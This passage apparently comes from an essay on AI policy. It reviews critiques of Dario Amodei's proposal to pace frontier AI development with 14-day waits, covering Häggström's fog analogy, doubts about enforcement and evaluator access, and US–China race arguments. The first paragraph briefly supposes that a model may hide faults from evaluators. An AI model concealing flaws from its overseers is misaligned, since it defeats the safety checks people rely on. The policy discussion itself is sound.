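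The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, six more generations might be enough to reach a critical level, and six waits of 14 days add up to only 12 weeks. The comparison suits a designer with a short planning horizon, who can't see where the edge is. How much slowing down helps depends on whether the driver can see far enough to stop in time, and 14 days is very little time to find a fault that a model may be hiding.

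Enforcement is another weakness. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's pretraining run and can't check when the new one starts. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment and security, and the company decides which work qualifies. Better training methods or debugging tools could easily help with non-exempt work too. Amodei also proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies, and they could check some of this. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely and promises to stop if it can't, but doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out.

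The objection with the most political weight is that competitors won't wait, which is what worried Good. Amodei argues that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent excuse for not slowing down.

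ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too, though probably by less. The longest delay Lifland forecasts from a 60–90 day wait is about five months, which would fit within the American lead on these figures. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, which is why he wants an agreement with China.
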